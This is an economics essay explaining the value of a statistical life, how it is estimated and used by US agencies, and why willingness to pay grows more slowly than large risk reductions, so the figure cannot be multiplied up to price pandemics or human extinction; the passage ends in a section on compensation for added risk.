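# Why the value of a statistical life cannot be multiplied up to the price of human extinction

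## What the value of a statistical life measures

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money for very small changes in their own risk of death. Economists estimate it from wages, purchases and surveys, and governments use it to judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, ranks it as the most influential economic parameter in evaluating regulations. Some writers have multiplied the VSL by the number of people alive to put a price on human extinction or on the risk of extinction from artificial intelligence.

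Viscusi gives the standard example. Ten thousand people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, so on average one of them will die. Each would pay $900 to remove the risk, so together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. This $9 million is the VSL, and it also equals one person's payment divided by that person's risk: $900 ÷ (1/10,000). Adding the payments is valid because all 10,000 people would actually pay $900.

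Each person in the example has decided what a slightly safer year is worth, and the $9 million is the sum of 10,000 of those decisions. It is not an amount for which any of them would agree to die. Nor is it what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person, as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stresses in *Mortality Risk Valuation*, its public guide to the subject. The VSL is a rate measured for small changes in risk, and it need not hold for large ones, just as a sprinter who covers ten meters in a second may not be able to keep up that pace for an hour.

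EPA attributes some of the confusion to the name, which sounds like the price of a person's life. It has proposed the term "value of mortality risk reduction" instead, measured in dollars per micro-risk, a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A VSL of $9 million would then be written as $9 per micro-risk.

### Statistical and identified lives

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the term in a 1968 essay, "The Life You Save May Be Your Own." *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf 2013) traces the problem behind it to 1950, when the RAND Corporation, a think tank working for the US Air Force, finished a study of the best mix of bombs and bombers for a first strike on the Soviet Union. RAND's analysts saw no way to quantify the lives of the crews, so they gave them no weight and recommended a large fleet of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys.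 The Air Force, many of whose senior officers had been pilots, was furious, and RAND's economists had to find a way to count lives. Schelling eventually asked what people would pay for a small reduction in risk, instead of what a life is worth.

Schelling also saw that people treat the two questions differently. In a passage that Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) quote in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, a six-year-old girl needs an expensive operation, and the post office is "swamped with nickels and dimes to save her." But if hospitals in Massachusetts deteriorate without a sales tax, and preventable deaths rise a little, few people give money. The girl is an identified life, while the people who would die in the hospitals are statistical lives, because nobody knows in advance who they will be.

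Psychology and politics explain part of the difference between what people pay to save an identified life and a statistical one. Donors respond to a single identifiable person, people pay extra to eliminate a risk entirely, and small groups with a lot at stake lobby better than large groups with a little. Pratt and Zeckhauser set these factors aside and look at how much risk each person bears. An operation for a dying girl takes her from certain death to some chance of living. A guardrail on a dangerous stretch of road may also save one life on average, by cutting the risk to each of a million passersby by one in a million. Even perfectly rational people would pay different totals in the two cases. The VSL applies to small changes in risk like those for the passersby, whereas a hazard that would kill everyone with near certainty puts everyone in the position of the girl without the operation.

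### The expected-utility model

The standard model, which Hammitt (2020) sets out in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, concerns one person and one period, usually a year. The person survives the year with probability s and has wealth w. Being alive with that wealth has utility u(alive, w), which takes in everything a survivor can look forward to: further years, health, future income. Dying with it has utility u(dead, w), which consists mostly of the good the money does for whoever inherits it. The person maximizes expected utility:

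U = s·u(alive, w) + (1 − s)·u(dead, w)

Now raise the survival probability by a tiny amount, ds. Expected utility rises by ds times the gap between living and dying, u(alive, w) − u(dead, w). Then take away a small sum of money, dw. Expected utility falls by dw times the marginal utility of money, meaning the extra utility that one more dollar brings, averaged over the two outcomes. With u′ for marginal utility, that average is s·u′(alive, w) + (1 − s)·u′(dead, w). The VSL, V, is the ratio dw/ds at which the gain and the loss cancel:

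V = [u(alive, w) − u(dead, w)] / [s·u′(alive, w) + (1 − s)·u′(dead, w)]

The numerator is how much better it is for the person to live through the year than to die in it. The denominator is the expected utility the person gives up by spending a dollar now. The person does not know whether they would have lived to use that dollar or left it to their heirs, so they weight the utility of each use by its probability.

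For most people the second use hardly counts. A 40-year-old American has about a 0.998 chance of surviving the year, so the denominator is nearly equal to the value of one more dollar to someone alive. A VSL of $9 million then means that living through the year is better than dying in it by about nine million times the value of one more dollar. A person can have this VSL while owning far less than $9 million, because the formula uses only the value of the next dollar, and someone who had already given up most of their wealth would miss each further dollar much more.

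Economists usually assume that people prefer survival, that a dollar is worth more to a person alive than dead, and that an extra dollar is worth no more to the rich than to the poor. The second assumption can fail. Pratt and Zeckhauser mention the earner whose family would lose an income just as it inherits, and who may buy life insurance for that reason. Where the assumptions hold, V rises with wealth, since richer people have more to lose by dying and miss a dollar less. V also rises as survival becomes less likely, because people spend more freely on survival when they are likely to die and money is worth less to them dead. This is called the dead-anyway effect. It is small at everyday levels of risk, where a fall in s from 0.998 to 0.99 raises V by less than 1 percent.

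### Willingness to pay and willingness to accept

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up for a stated reduction in risk. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take as compensation for a stated increase. Write Δ for the change in survival probability, positive when someone removes risk and negative when someone adds it. WTP is then the payment m that leaves the person exactly as well off as before:

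(s + Δ)·u(alive, w − m) + (1 − s − Δ)·u(dead, w − m) = s·u(alive, w) + (1 − s)·u(dead, w)

The same equation defines WTA. When Δ is negative, m comes out negative too, and the person receives money where before they paid it.

The payment and the compensation both start from the same person with the same wealth and chance of survival. If Δ is tiny, neither amount is large enough to change what a dollar is worth to that person, so both are roughly V times Δ. Hammitt works through a case with wealth of $60,000, a survival probability of 0.99, and a VSL of $10 million that rises in proportion to wealth. This person would pay $992 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk. Hammitt's formula gives $1,008 as the least the person would accept to bear an additional 1-in-10,000 risk. For a one-in-a-million risk, the two amounts differ by less than a cent.

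Some direct evidence also supports this. Viscusi cites a study he wrote with Kniesner and Ziliak of American workers who changed jobs, which found no statistically significant difference in VSL between those who moved to more dangerous jobs and those who moved to safer ones. For large risks the two measures diverge, because WTP cannot exceed what a person has, while WTA has no upper limit.

### Where the estimates come from

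Survival isn't sold directly, so economists infer its price from other choices, which in the United States are mostly choices about jobs. Adam Smith argued in 1776 that workers demand extra pay for unpleasant or dangerous work, and modern studies estimate the premium for danger by comparing wages in jobs with different death rates while controlling for other features of the job. Occasionally the premium is explicit. Viscusi reports that elephant handlers at the Philadelphia Zoo got an extra $1,000 a year because elephants are the most dangerous animals to keepers. More often it is a few hundred dollars included in the wage but not listed separately. In the 1970s, when Viscusi began this work, the average American worker had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from the job each year. By 2015 the risk was about 1 in 25,000, which at a VSL of $9 million corresponds to a premium of $360 a year.

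A wage premium is, strictly, a WTA, since the worker takes money to bear risk. Purchases show WTP, and economists have studied what people pay for safer used cars, smoke detectors, and houses away from environmental hazards. Wage and purchase studies can be combined into a single number only if WTP and WTA are nearly equal, which requires the risks to be small.

The $9 million is also only an average. Viscusi puts the VSL far below that for workers in high-risk jobs and at $20 million or more for those in safer jobs. Presumably the people who mind danger least, or need the money most, take the dangerous jobs.

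Researchers can survey people about any risk, but the answers are hard to trust. For small risks, the model predicts that doubling the risk reduction should roughly double WTP. Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo (2017), in *Peeling back the onion*, asked 1,000 French adults what they would pay for food grown with safer pesticides and used a statistical method to sort the responses into groups. Groups accounting for 58 percent of responses violated the model. In one of them, stated WTP greatly exceeded the respondents' income. The other 42 percent of responses were consistent with the model and implied a VSL of about €2 million for adults. The paper also describes an earlier French survey, by Desaigues and colleagues, in which people would pay only 1.6 times as much for a 5-in-1,000 reduction as for a 1-in-1,000 reduction, when theory predicts a ratio close to five.

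The evidence therefore covers a narrow range of risks. The average job risk is a few chances in 100,000 a year, and the surveys go up to perhaps 5 in 1,000, with answers that already fit the theory badly. Certain death is 25,000 times the average job risk and 200 times the largest survey risk. Anyone who applies the VSL to risks that large is relying on a model of how people would behave, because the data cover only much smaller risks.

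### The figures US agencies use

American regulators took up the VSL after a dispute in 1982 over a rule on informing workers about hazards. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which wanted the rule, regarded lives as too sacred to value. It therefore counted only the lost earnings and medical bills of the people who would die, which it called the "cost of death," and the rule failed its benefit-cost test. The government asked Viscusi to settle the dispute. He used a VSL of $3 million, about ten times the cost of death, and the rule passed easily. The Reagan administration then approved it.

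The figures are now much higher. The Department of Health and Human Services uses $14.1 million for 2026, with low and high values of $6.6 million and $21.5 million (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Little of this growth reflects new evidence about how people value safety, because both departments adjust an older estimate for inflation and rising incomes. The health department starts from $9.0 million in 2013 and assumes that the VSL rises by 1 percent for every 1 percent rise in real income.

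EPA recommends valuing a statistical life at $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, a figure it derived from 21 wage studies and five surveys. Fortune (2026) reports that the agency has recently used about $11.7 million. Estimates from individual studies vary widely around such averages, and a table from EPA (2017) includes one as low as $0.85 million.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission was one of two agencies that changed their practice in early 2026. In 2024 it had decided to test its analyses with a doubled VSL, about $26 million, for people under 18. It withdrew that guidance in February and went back to one VSL for all ages, citing thin evidence and the oddity of a value that halves when someone turns 18 (Federal Register, 2026).

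EPA made a larger change in January, when it issued a final rule on combustion turbines without putting any dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* (Reilly, 2026) called this a major break from precedent. The agency's stated reason was that earlier estimates had given "a false sense of precision." It told Axios, for *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), that not monetizing a health effect is different from not valuing it, and it promised to resume monetizing these effects once its models were good enough. EPA's public guide, which the agency last updated two weeks after the rule, still recommends a value of $7.4 million per statistical life. Fortune described the new value of a life as zero, but that was a columnist's interpretation.

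Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reject the agency's reasoning. They point out that EPA has published uncertainty ranges for its benefit estimates for decades, and that the new analysis still puts dollar figures on costs, which are uncertain too. The second point is hard to answer, because an analysis that prices only the costs will make weaker rules look better whatever the VSL is. But the dispute is mainly about pollution models and what belongs in a regulatory analysis, and it gives no reason to revise the estimates of what people pay for safety.

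In ordinary regulation, agencies apply the VSL to risks similar to those used to estimate it. A typical policy changes a person's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 10,000, according to *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (2026), and EPA puts the upper end for its rules at about 1 in 1,000. The COVID-19 pandemic involved larger changes in risk. In the economic model of *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic*, the change approached 1 in 100 in a single year, and the modelers adjusted the VSL for the size of the change.

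## Why willingness to pay grows more slowly than the risk removed

The pandemic modelers adjusted the VSL because a 1-in-100 risk is large enough to change the rate at which people trade money for safety. Someone who pays to remove a risk of that size ends up safer and poorer, and each change lowers what they would pay for more safety. Using the expected-utility model, Hammitt found that the rate falls very little until the payment takes up a large share of the person's money, and steeply after that.

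### The risk effect and the wealth effect

Suppose a person buys a large risk reduction in thin slices, each time paying the most they are willing to pay. The first payment is their original VSL, V0, times the size of the slice. Each purchase leaves them a little safer and with a little less money, which lowers their VSL for the next slice. WTP for the whole reduction is the sum of these payments, so it is less than V0 times the reduction but more than the final VSL times the reduction.

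Hammitt splits the fall in the VSL into two parts. The first is the risk effect. A safer person is more likely to be alive to use the money, which is the dead-anyway effect in reverse. For someone who places no value on money left to heirs, raising the probability of survival from s to s + Δ multiplies the VSL by s/(s + Δ). If that probability rises from 0.99 to 1, the VSL falls by 1 percent. The fall is smaller for people who care about their heirs, because they value the money whether they live or die.

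The second part is the wealth effect. A payment of m out of wealth w multiplies the VSL by (1 − m/w)^e, where e is the wealth elasticity of the VSL, the percentage by which the VSL rises when wealth rises by 1 percent. Someone who has spent half their wealth has half their original VSL if e = 1, and an eighth of it if e = 3. At ordinary chances of survival, the risk effect lowers the VSL by at most about 1 percent, and nearly all of the decline comes from the wealth effect.

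### Deriving the amount a person would pay

Let w now stand for the wealth the person has left after buying a risk reduction of Δ. Putting the two effects together, their VSL at that point is

V = V0 · [s0/(s0 + Δ)] · (w/w0)^e

where s0 and w0 are the survival probability and wealth they started with. The next slice, dΔ, costs V·dΔ, so wealth changes by dw = −V·dΔ. When e = 1, dividing both sides by w puts everything about wealth on the left and everything about risk on the right:

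dw/w = −(s0·V0/w0) · dΔ/(s0 + Δ)

Each side integrates to a logarithm. Since the person has w0 before buying anything,

ln[w(Δ)/w0] = −(s0·V0/w0) · ln(1 + Δ/s0)

and therefore

w(Δ) = w0 · (1 + Δ/s0)^(−s0·V0/w0)

WTP is what has gone, w0 − w(Δ). For any other value of e the same steps give

w(Δ) = [w0^(1−e) − (1 − e) · (s0·V0/w0^e) · ln(1 + Δ/s0)]^(1/(1−e))

Both formulas assume that money is worth nothing to the person after death, which makes the risk effect as large as possible. Someone who cares about heirs would pay somewhat more. When Δ is negative, the formulas give the compensation a person would need to accept added risk.

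When e = 1 and survival is already likely, the first formula simplifies to a person paying about 1 − exp(−V0·Δ/w0) of their wealth, where V0·Δ/w0 is the bill from multiplying the VSL by the risk, as a share of wealth. If this bill is 1 percent of their wealth, they would pay almost exactly that. They would pay 39 percent of their wealth if the bill were 50 percent, and 63 percent if it were everything they own. Whether a risk is "small" enough for the VSL to apply therefore depends on the person's wealth as well as on the probability.

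### What the formula gives for a household with $60,000

Hammitt applies the formulas to the person described earlier, who has wealth of $60,000, a VSL of $10 million and a survival probability of 0.99. The table shows the most this person would pay, with the average rate (the payment divided by the risk removed) in parentheses.

| Risk removed | Linear multiplication | e = 1 | e = 3 | e = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
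| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $992 ($9.92 million) | $976 ($9.76 million) | $925 ($9.25 million) |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $9,210 ($9.21 million) | $8,040 ($8.04 million) | $5,810 ($5.81 million) |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $48,600 ($4.86 million) | $31,100 ($3.11 million) | $15,900 ($1.59 million) |

With e = 1, increasing the risk removed from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 multiplies the payment by 9.3, which is close to proportional. Increasing it again to 1 in 100 multiplies the payment by only 5.3. Across both increases, the average rate (the payment divided by the risk removed) falls from $9.9 million to $4.9 million. The rate on the last slice of risk is much lower than that average, because after paying $48,600 the person has $11,400 left and a VSL of about $1.9 million.

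Linear multiplication fails even at the 1 percent risk in the bottom row, where it implies that someone who has $60,000 would pay $100,000 to remove the risk.

### How fast the VSL rises with wealth

Economists have not settled the value of e. Most of the estimates Hammitt reviews are of the income elasticity, because surveys and wage data seldom record wealth. Surveys that compare richer and poorer respondents usually give an elasticity below 1, often below 0.5. Reviews that pool wage studies give about 0.5 to 1.0. In *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Viscusi and Masterman (2017) used 953 estimates from 68 labor market studies and found an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1.0 in other countries.

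Studies of a single population over time give higher income elasticities. Costa and Kahn estimated the VSL of American workers for each decade from 1940 to 1980, and its growth implies an elasticity of 1.5 to 2.0. Surveys in the Chinese city of Chengdu in 2005 and 2016 imply an elasticity of 3.0. These figures are accurate only if higher incomes caused the whole increase in the VSL, and much else changed in Chengdu between the surveys.

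Theory also points to higher values of e. Under common assumptions about bequests, the standard model implies that e exceeds relative risk aversion, θ, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. Estimates of θ start at around 1, and many are above 5, so an elasticity of 0.5 is too low to fit the model. Evans and Smith showed that e need not exceed θ when people can change how many hours they work. The low estimates may therefore still be right, but then the simple model behind the formula is missing something.

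Using these estimates for a one-time payment is also a problem because they mostly compare people whose incomes differ permanently, while someone who pays heavily for safety this year may be back to normal next year. Hammitt uses a two-period model to show that a temporary loss lowers the VSL by less than a permanent loss of the same size, because the future the person is protecting is as good as before. For a temporary loss, e is only slightly above θ.

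A lower e makes the predicted payments larger. With the American range of 0.5 to 0.7, the general formula predicts that the person with $60,000 would pay between $54,000 and $58,000 to remove a 1-in-100 risk. Hammitt describes 3 as the top of the existing estimates and 10 as far above them. Even at 10, the person would give up more than a quarter of their wealth to remove the same risk.

### Whether anyone would pay $48,600

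Hammitt doubts that a household would pay $48,600 out of $60,000. American households near the middle of the income distribution spend about $54,000 a year, including $18,600 on housing, $9,400 on transportation and $7,200 on food. The $11,400 left after such a payment would not cover housing. He finds $9,000 for a 1-in-1,000 risk conceivable. *Valuing COVID Mortality Risks*, from the Harvard Center for Health Decision Science, casts doubt even on that. People report being willing to pay $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 reduction, it notes, but most would find it hard to pay $10,000 for 1 in 1,000.

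In his June 2020 working paper, Hammitt called the model's values for large risks "implausibly large." In the journal version, published that November, he offered two explanations without choosing between them.

One reason is that people keep mental accounts. They set aside part of their income for health and safety and are reluctant to add money meant for rent or food, however good the offer. Beattie and colleagues suggested that many survey respondents similarly seem to name a sum that would not seriously disrupt their normal spending, whatever the size of the risk reduction. A person who never spends more than a fifth of their income on safety behaves as if their VSL were five times as sensitive to money as the usual estimates suggest.

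The other explanation is that the model is right. Survival may be worth so much that people would exhaust their resources to remove a risk of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, and we rarely see them do so because few are clearly offered the choice. Hammitt notes that studies attribute more than 60 percent of personal bankruptcies in the United States to medical spending. The bankruptcies are weak support, since many patients learn the price only after treatment and never chose to give up their savings for a known improvement in survival.

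Spending on this scale would also create new risks, because poorer people die younger. Viscusi estimated that people spend about 10 cents of each extra dollar on reducing their risk of death. Taking a dollar away therefore removes about 10 cents of safety spending, so a person who pays at the VSL to remove a small risk takes on other risks about a tenth as large. The fraction would presumably be greater for someone who had just given up most of their wealth. The formula accounts for this only if Δ is the fall in total risk, after subtracting the risk the payment creates.

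### How the choice of budget moves the bend

The $60,000 in these calculations is the median annual income of American households, which Hammitt treats as wealth. It falls between two measures of median household wealth, $95,000 with home equity and $30,000 without it. None of these figures includes future earnings, which for most working people are worth far more than their savings.

Suppose instead that a person can draw on lifetime wealth of $2 million, about 40 years' earnings at $50,000 a year. With e = 1 and the same VSL of $10 million, the formula gives about $97,000 for removing a 1 percent risk, compared with $100,000 under linear scaling. That is about 5 percent of this person's wealth, whereas paying for the same reduction would leave the first person destitute. For removing a 10 percent risk, starting from a survival probability of 0.9 and a VSL of $10 million at that point, the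 formula gives about $755,000, compared with $1 million under linear scaling.

The next table applies the formula with e = 1 to three budgets. The smallest, $12,000, is what a person with $60,000 could spend if they kept a fifth of it in a mental account for safety.

| Risk removed | $12,000 | $60,000 | $2 million | Linear multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $960 | $992 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
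| 1 in 1,000 | $6,780 | $9,210 | $9,970 | $10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $12,000 | $48,600 | $97,100 | $100,000 |

In the top row, the budget hardly affects WTP, so economists can estimate the VSL from job risks without asking how much a worker could borrow. In the bottom row, it changes WTP by a factor of eight. The linear bill equals the whole budget at a risk of 0.12 percent for the first person, 0.6 percent for the second and 20 percent for the third. At those risks, WTP is already well below the linear bill.

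Which budget is right depends on who pays and for how long. A family paying cash this year cannot spend its earnings from 2050, and most lenders would not advance them for this purpose. A government can come closer. Hammitt points out that it can borrow to spread the cost of a safety measure over later years, so that people give up fewer dollars at once and each one hurts less. People can use savings to get through a single bad year, but they have to pay for protection against a permanent hazard out of each year's income. For a one-time public program paid for with debt, a budget per person nearer the $2 million seems reasonable to me, though it assumes that people will go on working and paying taxes afterward.

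A person cannot pay more than their budget to remove a risk. Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour (2021) estimated this limit in *Valuing Life as an Asset, as a Statistic, and at Gunpoint*.

 

One model of how people invest in their health and earning power, fitted to data, estimated that a person would pay $251,000 to avoid certain death. The same people had future earnings worth about $300,000 and a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $4.98 million. A single set of preferences produces both the $251,000 and the VSL, because willingness to pay rises steeply over the first small reductions in risk and then flattens as people run out of money. Using the VSL as the price of avoiding certain death would therefore overstate what these people could pay by a factor of about 20.

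### The dead-anyway effect

The risk effect was small in the examples above because the person was very likely to survive. For someone likely to die, it is large and makes them willing to pay more. *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* (Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt, 2022) illustrates this with Russian roulette, an analogy taken from Zeckhauser and Viscusi. A rational player with a six-chamber revolver should pay more to go from five bullets to four than from two to one, although each change removes the same 1-in-6 chance of death. This is because a player facing five bullets will probably not live to spend the money.

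Suppose a player has lifetime wealth of $2 million, e = 1, no wish to leave money to anyone, and a VSL of $10 million when the chance of survival is 0.99. Under the formula, this player would pay about $1.94 million to go from five bullets to four, $1.34 million to go from two to one, and $1.19 million to remove the last bullet. Multiplying the $10 million VSL by the 1/6 drop in the chance of death gives $1.67 million every time, which is too little for the first change and too much for the other two.

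With five bullets in the gun, the player's VSL is about $59 million, six times its everyday level. At that rate, removing one bullet would cost $9.9 million, but the player has only $2 million. The dead-anyway effect raises the amount the player would pay for a very small reduction in risk, but not the most the player can pay for any reduction.

Hammitt finds the same pattern for a person with $60,000 whose chance of surviving the year is only 0.5, perhaps because of a serious diagnosis. Their VSL can be as high as $19.8 million. With e = 1, they would pay $1,950 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk, nearly twice what a healthy person would. For a 1-in-100 risk they would pay $57,700, only 19 percent more than the healthy person's $48,600, because that is already nearly all their money. Raising their chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth practically the whole $60,000 to them, an average of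 just $600,000 per statistical life.

Some scholars think that policy should ignore the dead-anyway effect. Porat and Tabbach's *Risk of Death* (2010) describes a patient with $4 million, no family and a 40 percent chance of survival, who spends $500,000 on an operation that raises the chance to 50 percent. The patient still has a 50 percent chance of dying after the operation, and so counts only half of its cost. Other people could have used the full $500,000 whether or not the patient lived. The patient also counts the pleasure of spending the remaining fortune as a benefit of surviving, although somebody else would enjoy that money if the patient died. The patient values life itself at $1 million, so the 10-point increase in the chance of survival is worth $100,000 to society.

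Porat and Tabbach conclude that regulators should scale willingness to pay down by the probability that the person dies anyway, and should disregard wealth. Pratt and Zeckhauser had already recommended the first correction but not the second. Both arguments depend on someone being left to use the money. That is a safe assumption for one patient or one dangerous road, but not for a hazard that would kill everyone, because money saved on prevention would then be worth nothing to anybody.

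### Estimates for COVID-19 and other large risks

Before the pandemic, economists had tested the size of the correction mostly with hypothetical examples. Viscusi (2010), in *Policy Challenges of the Heterogeneity of the Value of Statistical Life*, considered a person with an income of $27,200 and a VSL of $7 million who could reduce a risk of death from 10 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. According to Hammitt, Viscusi's calculation gave a WTP of $5,825, more than a fifth of their income. The average WTP per unit of risk removed was still only 8 percent below the VSL.

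Cardoso and Dahis found gaps of a similar size when they valued social distancing in the United States in 2020. Hammitt reports that their average rate was 9 percent below the VSL with θ = 1 and 15 percent below it with θ = 1.4. In a later article, *Calculating the economic value of non-marginal mortality risk reductions* (2024), Cardoso and Dahis warn that multiplying the VSL by the number of deaths prevented, the usual practice in public health, is inaccurate for large changes in risk, and they give formulas to replace it.

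The gap was much wider in Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*. They asked what share of one year's consumption everyone should be willing to give up to avoid all the deaths from an uncontrolled pandemic, counting each person's utility equally. They took a death rate of 0.81 percent from an early study by Imperial College London and estimated that the average victim would lose 14.5 years of life. They derived the value of a year of life from EPA's VSL. Dividing $7.4 million by the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old has left gives $185,000 a year, or about six times average consumption. The linear answer is then

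0.0081 × 14.5 × 6 = 0.705

or 70.5 percent of a year's consumption. This treats the last dollar that people give up as no more painful to lose than the first. When Hall and colleagues allowed the pain to increase, using θ = 2, the answer fell to 41.3 percent.

With θ = 2, the corrected share of consumption that people would give up is the linear share divided by one plus the linear share, which is 0.705/1.705, or 0.413. Hammitt's general formula gives the same result for e = 2 with a year's consumption as the budget, apart from the small risk effect. The corrected share stays below 100 percent whatever the death rate. If the virus had been twice as deadly, linear multiplication would have given a share of 141 percent, while the corrected share would have been 59 percent.

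Hall and colleagues also ran the calculation with a death rate of 0.44 percent, a lower estimate they considered defensible given antibody tests in Indiana. This lowers the linear answer to 38.4 percent and the corrected one to 27.7 percent. The correction is large at either death rate because they charge the whole cost to a single year. They acknowledge that spreading the cost over several years would bring the corrected answer closer to the linear one. Jones later used the pandemic as a benchmark for spending on AI risk.

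Other economists priced the pandemic with linear multiplication. In *Does Social Distancing Matter?*, Greenstone and Nigam (2020) estimated that moderate distancing would save 1.7 million American lives and valued them at about $8 trillion, using a VSL that varied by age. That is $60,000 per household, as much as the median household earned in a year. By the formulas above, a household paying out of one year's income would give up about 63 percent of that $60,000 if e = 1, or 50 percent if e = 2. In its summary of the paper, the Becker Friedman Institute described the $8 trillion as probably an underestimate because it left out illness and the relief from uncertainty. Those are real omissions, but the institute did not mention that households have limited budgets, which would lower the total.

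Forty-one percent of American consumption in late 2019 comes to $6.1 trillion a year. Hall and colleagues assumed a million more deaths than Greenstone and Nigam did but arrived at a lower total. Without the correction, their inputs would have given more than $10 trillion.

Thunström, Newbold, Finnoff and colleagues (2020), in *The Benefits and Costs of Using Social Distancing to Flatten the Curve*, valued 1.24 million lives at $10 million each, for a total of $12.4 trillion. After subtracting the economic costs of distancing, they estimated its net benefit at $5.2 trillion. Zingales arrived at $65 trillion, more than four years of American consumption, by assuming 7.2 million deaths and 50 lost years for each victim. Those two assumptions explain most of the gap between that figure and the others. But a sum that large should have raised the question of who could pay it.

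A pandemic can pose a large risk while each decision about it changes the risk only slightly. Hammitt's examples are reopening schools or certain kinds of business. The ordinary VSL may be close enough for such decisions, with some allowance for the dead-anyway effect if the remaining danger is high. The correction matters when someone prices the removal of the whole risk at once.

### Surveys of large risk reductions

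All of these figures come from models. Researchers could check them by asking people what they would pay for large reductions in risk, but they have rarely done so, because dividing the answer by the risk reduction gives an average rate that is lower than the VSL they want to measure. They usually ask about risks as small as 1 in 100,000, which many respondents cannot picture. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues cite a review of 405 VSL estimates in which fewer than a fifth showed that people would pay any more for a larger reduction.

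These failures are not evidence that the VSL declines, although they can look like it. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, for example, Liu and colleagues asked about 1,500 people in Taiwan what they would pay for a vaccine. The answers implied a VSL of $3 million to $12 million, with higher values for smaller reductions in risk. But the vaccine would have reduced the risk of dying by at most about 6 in 100,000. Paying for such a small reduction leaves a person almost as rich as before, so Hammitt's formula predicts no noticeable decline in the VSL. The respondents were probably reacting more to the disease than to the stated risks.

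Herrera-Araujo and colleagues propose asking about risks measured in percentages, which people understand and remember better, and then correcting the answers. Let m be a person's WTP, r their initial risk of death, Δ the reduction on offer and w their wealth. In the simple case where only the risk of death changes, their correction is

V = (∂m/∂r + ∂m/∂Δ) / (1 − ∂m/∂w)

The researcher needs to know how WTP changes with the initial risk, the size of the reduction and wealth. The first term in the numerator removes the risk effect, and the denominator removes the wealth effect, leaving the VSL the person had before paying anything. Most surveys already vary the size of the reduction and record income, but few vary the initial risk.

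No existing survey had everything the method required, so Herrera-Araujo and colleagues tested it on simulated people. They generated 1,000 data sets of 5,000 people each and modeled the questions on a real European survey about cancer. The large offers cut the chance of getting cancer by about 9 in 1,000 on average and the death rate among patients by about 16 in 100. Dividing WTP by the risk reduction understated the true VSL by 37 percent with θ = 1 and by 30 percent with θ = 0.6. The corrected method recovered the true VSL.

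The simulation shows that the algebra works if people follow the model, but it does not test whether real people do. Its percentages also do not apply to real populations. With θ = 1, the simulated people have a VSL of roughly ten times their wealth, whereas the VSL in Hammitt's example is 167 times wealth. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues hope to run the survey on real respondents. They expect the prices to be hard to choose, because the model predicts that people would give up a sizable part of their income.

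The closest thing to such a survey asked about the risk of bankruptcy instead of a dollar amount. Shrime and colleagues, including Hammitt, told a nationally representative panel of Americans to imagine they had a fatal disease. Respondents chose between treatments with different chances of a cure and of staying solvent, each ranging from 10 to 90 percent. On average, they valued an increase in the chance of a cure five times as much as an equal increase in the chance of staying solvent.

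Individual answers varied widely around the average. Hammitt reports that 31 percent of respondents cared only about the cure and 9 percent only about staying solvent, while 49 percent valued the cure between two and five times as much as solvency. The remaining 11 percent gave answers that made no sense, preferring either a cure or solvency alone to having both. The results do not show how much anyone would pay, because respondents did not have to go bankrupt, and even real bankruptcy leaves a person with some income and possessions. But they suggest that many people would accept financial ruin for a large enough improvement in their chance of survival, which makes the $48,600 somewhat easier to believe.

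## Why the compensation for accepting a risk grows faster than the risk

A household that spends $48,600 of its $60,000 to remove a 1-in-100 risk of death has little left to pay for more safety. If a company wants to expose the household to an extra 1-in-100 risk, the household's budget no longer limits the sum, because the company would pay it. The appropriate measure is then the household's willingness to accept (WTA) compensation for the risk.

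Cost-benefit analysis assigns the two measures in the same way. *Trying to Value a Life* (Broome, 1978) describes the usual test, in which analysts ask those who would gain from a project how much they would pay for the gain, and those who would lose how little they would accept as full compensation. Someone the project endangers counts as a loser if they had a right to be free of the danger. If the company already had the right to create the danger, the household would have to pay it to stop, and WTP would be the measure. WTP also fits a danger that nobody created, such as a natural epidemic.

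### Running the formula in reverse

Hammitt's formula also covers added risk, where Δ is negative. Each slice of risk that a person accepts for money leaves them less safe and richer. Both changes raise their VSL, so the next slice costs more. With e = 1, the total compensation is

WTA = w0 · [(1 + Δ/s0)^(−s0·V0/w0) − 1]

For the person with $60,000, a VSL of $10 million and a survival probability of 0.99, the exponent is −165. An extra 1-in-100 risk makes the number in parentheses 0.98/0.99, and raising that to the power of −165 gives 5.34. To accept the risk, the person would need 5.34 times their present wealth, or about $260,000 on top of the $60,000 they already have.

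The table gives the compensation for four added risks. "None" means that no sum would be enough.

| Added risk | Linear multiplication | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 2 | e = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,004 | $1,008 | $1,017 | $1,026 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $10,400 | $10,900 | $12,000 | $13,500 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $143,000 | $260,000 | None | None |
| 1 in 10 | $1 million | $5.7 million | $2.6 trillion | None | None |

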